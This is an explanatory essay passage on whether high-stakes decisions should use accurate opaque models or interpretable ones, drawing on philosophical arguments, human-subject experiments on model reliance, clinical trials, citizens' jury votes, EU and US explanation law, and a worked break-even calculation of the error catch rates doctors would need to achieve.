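Some interpretable models predict as well as opaque ones, so choosing them sacrifices no performance. The choice is harder for tasks such as reading medical scans, where an opaque model may be clearly more accurate than any model a person could follow. People disagree about these cases partly because they value different things. They also disagree about whether people make better decisions with a model they can understand, a question researchers have tested.

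### The argument for accuracy

David Weinberger argued in 2018, in a post that Quartz reported, that people build models with few enough variables to keep in their heads, while machine learning can produce working models that nobody can reduce to that size. Forcing such a model into a readable form, he argued, would remove the detail that made it accurate. Weinberger would instead regulate what a system is optimised for. The public could decide whether self-driving cars should favour speed or safety without knowing how their networks work.

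The pneumonia models are a difficult case for this proposal. Predicting who would die was a sensible goal, but it did not suit the decision about whom to send home. The developers should have chosen a better goal, as Weinberger could reply, but they noticed the problem only because the asthma rule was readable.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that in medicine, where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood, as Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials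 showed that the theory was wrong. A less accurate model leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for these harms.

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate model does not necessarily help patients, because doctors may ignore or misunderstand its output. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. This tendency is more common when people find the algorithm opaque. Patients do not benefit from a more accurate model if doctors refuse to use it, even if the refusal is only a prejudice.

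This objection also applies to the comparison with aspirin, because drug trials measure what happens to patients, while most tests of diagnostic models measure predictions on stored records. But London also calls for trials that compare models with standard care by their effects on patients. If an opaque model had better effects than standard care in such a trial, the objection would mostly fail. Until someone runs one, scoring a few points higher on stored records is weak evidence that a model will help patients do better.

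### The argument for readable models

Rudin's case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions has three premises. People must be able to find and contest errors that could deprive someone of their freedom or harm their health. A separate explanation of an opaque model may be wrong about the decision in dispute. A readable model usually loses little accuracy, and the evidence for this is strongest on noisy tabular data. Rudin still sees a use for opaque models during development, to find out how much accuracy is achievable. A bank that followed this advice would train both kinds and know how much accuracy it gave up by using the readable one.

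*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) challenges the second and third premises by turning an opaque model's explanations into predictors and testing how well they predict the real outcomes. The opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, a readable GAM 0.900, and the predictor built from SHAP explanations 0.895. On these figures, an institution could keep the more accurate model and still give people nearly as much information about the task as the GAM would.

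That fairly answers the claim that such explanations are uninformative, but it doesn't help someone who wants to contest a decision. AUC measures performance over everyone, so a predictor with a good AUC can still give the wrong reasons for a particular applicant. Explanations can also easily go wrong in practice. In the paper, reading the first entry in a tool's output, which is the obvious choice, reversed every local explanation.

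A more serious problem for Rudin's first premise is that being able to read a model helps people contest its errors only if they notice them, and experiments suggest that they often don't.

### Letting the task decide

Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that there is a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only when nobody can have both and neither option is clearly better overall. In many tasks, one of these conditions fails. The first fails in predicting who will be arrested again, where a short rule based on age and past crimes does as well as COMPAS. The second fails for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists treat its predictions as hypotheses to check in the laboratory, so they have good reason to use the most accurate model available.

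For medical images, both accuracy and interpretability matter, but opaque networks usually predict best. Grote and Buchholz suggest a compromise in which the network compares parts of a picture with known examples, an approach Rudin accepts for images. One such network for mammograms came close to the best accuracy, though Grote and Buchholz acknowledge that it is "interpretable" only in a weaker sense.

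An obvious objection to "it depends on the task" is that it gives no answer in the cases people argue about, where the readable model performs somewhat worse and both performance and readability matter. Grote and Buchholz also want to settle the choice without moral judgements, but their own example seems to rely on one. A wrong protein structure wastes some laboratory time, while a wrong diagnosis can kill someone, and that difference is a large part of why an unexplained prediction is acceptable in the laboratory. They can fairly answer that they claim to resolve only some cases. Resolving those is useful, but the dispute over medical imaging remains largely unsettled.

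Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They trained models to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The best opaque model was right about 89% of the time on both tasks, and the best readable one about 88%. But they assumed that the school could tutor, and the county could inspect, only a quarter of the students and houses respectively. Among the quarter of students that the models ranked highest, the best model of each kind was right 77% of the time. Among the corresponding quarter of houses, the opaque model was right 85% of the time and the readable one 78%. The loss of accuracy therefore depended on the task and on how people would use the predictions.

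They then asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property to each use one opaque model and one readable model. Everyone received a list of the inputs that mattered most overall. People with a readable model also saw its formula or tree diagram, and some of those with an opaque model saw SHAP scores. Participants had to guess what the model would predict for one student or house, and name the model's most important input. On average, they did about equally well with both kinds of model and found the readable ones more confusing. Many of those who saw a decision tree named the question at the top as the most important input, whether or not it was.

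These results are weaker evidence for opaque models than they seem. Participants' opaque model was a random forest, not the more accurate boosted trees. In the top quarter, the forest was no more accurate than the better of the two readable models they saw. Bell and colleagues also admit that the question about the most important input confused people, because it showed them one case but asked about the whole model. Finally, people who correctly guess a model's output may not recognise a bad rule in it.

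### Whether people notice mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly through four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Some used a model with two inputs and others used one with eight, and half of each group could see the weights. Both models showed the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

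In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight inputs, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 per bathroom, its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this estimate less than people who could not, even though the $350,000 was on their screen. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who saw the weights also made larger errors on it. People without any model did better than everyone who had one.

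A second experiment with prices a tenth as high gave the same results. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers measured how far they then moved towards it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's and $u_2$ is the person's final one. Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the simplest readable model as for the opaque one with eight inputs. But people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

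In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Too much information therefore seems to have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and a simple warning helped more than the weights did.

Grote and Buchholz are cautious about such studies because the participants are rarely experts, have little reason to try hard, and have never used the model before. The confusion might fade with practice. The experiments also tested only people who use a model to make individual decisions. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule were helping to develop a model and had time to study it. The apartment experiments provide no evidence that this kind of reading is useless.

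### Trials with doctors

Trials with medical staff are more encouraging, though the benefits are mostly modest. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with only the AI's diagnosis and later with an explanation as well. The explanation named the features that dermatologists look for and marked where they were. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. On 16 images, that is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

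The images were the same both times, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them again. Still, the explanations did not require a less accurate model. The AI's own balanced accuracy was 86.5% on one set of test images and 76.9% on another, compared with 83.6% and 77.1% for a standard network.

Studies usually find larger improvements when they add predictions and explanations together. In *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026), nine doctors and medical students predicted which of 205 patients would need to go back on a ventilator. With the model's help, their accuracy rose from 59.5% to 73.2%, and they worked about four times as fast. Because they received its predictions and explanations at the same time, the result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

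The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covered 34 studies that measured clinical decisions. Of these, 23 found an improvement and four found no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. In one of the 23, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations. The review also found that explanations increased doctors' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. More trust is good if the model is right, but it can also stop doctors from checking the model's output.

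Doctors sometimes trust such systems too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

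*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports a widespread concern that opaque systems in particular encourage too much trust, because doctors treat them as authorities. Research on algorithm aversion instead predicts that doctors will reject systems they can't understand. Both can happen, so a hospital can't assume that opacity will make its staff either too trusting or too suspicious.

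### What people choose

In 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry each spent five days considering whether AI systems should provide explanations if that made them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how the 36 jurors voted after hearing from expert witnesses. They chose between a system with a full explanation and below-expert accuracy, one with a partial explanation and expert accuracy, and one with no explanation and above-expert accuracy.

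| Scenario | Full explanation | Partial explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly, and that doctors seldom explain how they reached one anyway. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors worried that the data used in criminal justice were biased, and they wanted people to be able to challenge decisions there.

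The vote gives qualified support to London's view of medicine. The organisers invented the accuracy levels and told jurors they had to choose between accuracy and explanation, although in some medical tasks a readable model is just as accurate. The witnesses in the health scenarios were a kidney patient and a stroke charity worker, while those in the other scenarios were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reached a similar conclusion through surveys, but its trade-off task also told participants that more accurate AI is often harder to explain.

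People who have to defend a prediction seem to choose differently. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) studied 40 experts at a German car manufacturer who estimate what new products will cost to make. The experts could choose between three models. The simplest, which estimated costs from similar past products, had an average error of 13.8 on a normalised scale, compared with 11.0 for a linear regression and 8.8 for gradient-boosted trees, the opaque option.

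Each expert chose a model for 16 situations. They picked the boosted trees only 26% of the time, the regression 47% and the simplest model 27%. Explanations mattered more to them early in a project and when the estimate was far above the target cost. Hammann and Wouters attribute this to uncertainty about the task, which makes people want to question a model and try different assumptions. When the estimate was far above the target, the experts would also have to tell colleagues why the product was too expensive.

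This may explain part of the difference between patients and doctors. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey in which 88% of responding physicians preferred explainable AI, though it did not ask them to give up accuracy for it. Doctors have to answer for decisions whose results their patients live with. Neither group's preference shows which system would produce better decisions, but doctors may not use a system if their hospital ignores their preferences.

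### What the law requires

Laws on explaining decisions, unlike the rules on training-content summaries, are meant to help the person affected by a decision or the organisation making it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with serious effects on them. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, part of the law's non-binding introduction.

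In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice settled much of the uncertainty about the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as too poor. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must disclose that information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

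The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that judge people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that harm them and of the main elements of those decisions. This right does not cover some high-risk systems, such as those classed as high-risk only because they are part of a medical device.

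The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the act, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B have long required a lender that rejects an applicant to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender can't merely report that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender considered, that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

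None of these rules demands a complete explanation, and the European court ruled that even a complete one can be inadequate if people can't understand it. Rao's trilemma concerns readable explanations that are right on every input, so it doesn't make any of these rules impossible to obey. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* defends the same approach on philosophical grounds, arguing that an incomplete explanation can often be enough to assess a decision.

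A partial explanation still has to be true, however. A bank that used the surrogate tree from the earlier example would tell northern applicants that it had rejected them because of their debt, when the forest had considered only their address.

Identifying the principal reasons is also harder for an opaque model. The American commentary suggests comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average score on that factor. This works for a scorecard, which gives every factor its own points. A forest doesn't, and methods such as LIME and SHAP can give different estimates of how much each factor contributed to its result. But the bank can still report what happens when it changes an input. The law therefore seldom forces a lender to give up an accurate model, although complying is much easier with a readable one.

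### Finding the break-even point

Suppose an opaque model diagnoses 93% of patients correctly and a readable one 90%. For every 1,000 patients, the opaque model makes 70 errors and the readable one 100. If the readable model helps doctors notice its errors, the useful comparison is between the errors that remain after doctors have checked each model's results.

Suppose also that doctors catch 20% of the opaque model's 70 errors, so 56 reach patients. If they caught 20% of the readable model's 100 errors too, 80 would reach patients. The readable model is the better choice if doctors catch more than 44% of its errors, because fewer than 56 would then reach patients.

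In general, if the opaque and readable models have error rates $e_O$ and $e_R$, and doctors catch a share $c_O$ of the opaque model's errors, the break-even catch rate for the readable model is

$$c_R = 1-\frac{e_O}{e_R}\,(1-c_O)$$

The ratio of the error rates matters more than the gap between them. In the table, the gap is always three points and the opaque model's catch rate is always 20%.

| Accuracy of the opaque model | Accuracy of the readable model | Catch rate at which the choice flips |
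|---|---|---|
| 73% | 70% | 28% |
| 93% | 90% | 44% |
| 99% | 96% | 80% |

If a readable model is three percentage points less accurate than an opaque one, doctors can make up for the difference by catching slightly more errors when both models are often wrong. When the opaque model is almost perfect, the same gap means the readable model makes four times as many errors, and doctors would have to catch nearly all of them.

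The mammogram experiment suggests realistic catch rates. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were still right about 20% of the time, and very experienced ones about 46%. A readable model that is 90% accurate would have to raise these rates to 44% and about 62% to match a less readable model that is 93% accurate. In none of the trials above did readability alone improve catch rates that much, and in the apartment experiments, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's largest mistake. A hospital would therefore need its own evidence before giving up three percentage points of accuracy in the hope of better checking.

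Doctors can also overrule a model when it is right. If they wrongly reject 1% of the opaque model's correct diagnoses and 2% of the readable model's, they add about 9 errors to the first and 18 to the second, which raises the break-even catch rate from 44% to about 53%. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. A hospital that considers a missed cancer ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should weight the errors that way, which could change the result in either direction.

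A larger problem is that the 93% may be wrong. The pneumonia models scored well on test patients despite the asthma rule. If a similar hidden fault caused wrong diagnoses for another 4% of patients once the hospital started using the opaque model, its accuracy there would be 89%. The readable model would then be more accurate even before any doctor checked a result, provided its developers had found and removed the fault. This is a stronger reason to choose a readable model than the hope that busy doctors will catch its errors one at a time, but it applies mainly where the records may differ from the decisions people will use the model for.

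A hospital may not have to choose between performance and explanation. van der Veer and colleagues suggest that developers could show users the results of a simple model alongside those of a complex one. Suppose both models predict whether each of 1,000 patients has a disease. The complex model is wrong about 70 patients. The simple model is right about 35 of those 70, but wrong about 65 others whom the complex model diagnoses correctly, so the models disagree about 100 patients. If doctors re-examined those 100 and diagnosed them all correctly, the errors would fall from 70 to 35. But if both models had learned the same mistake from the same records, they would agree, so doctors would not re-examine the patients affected.
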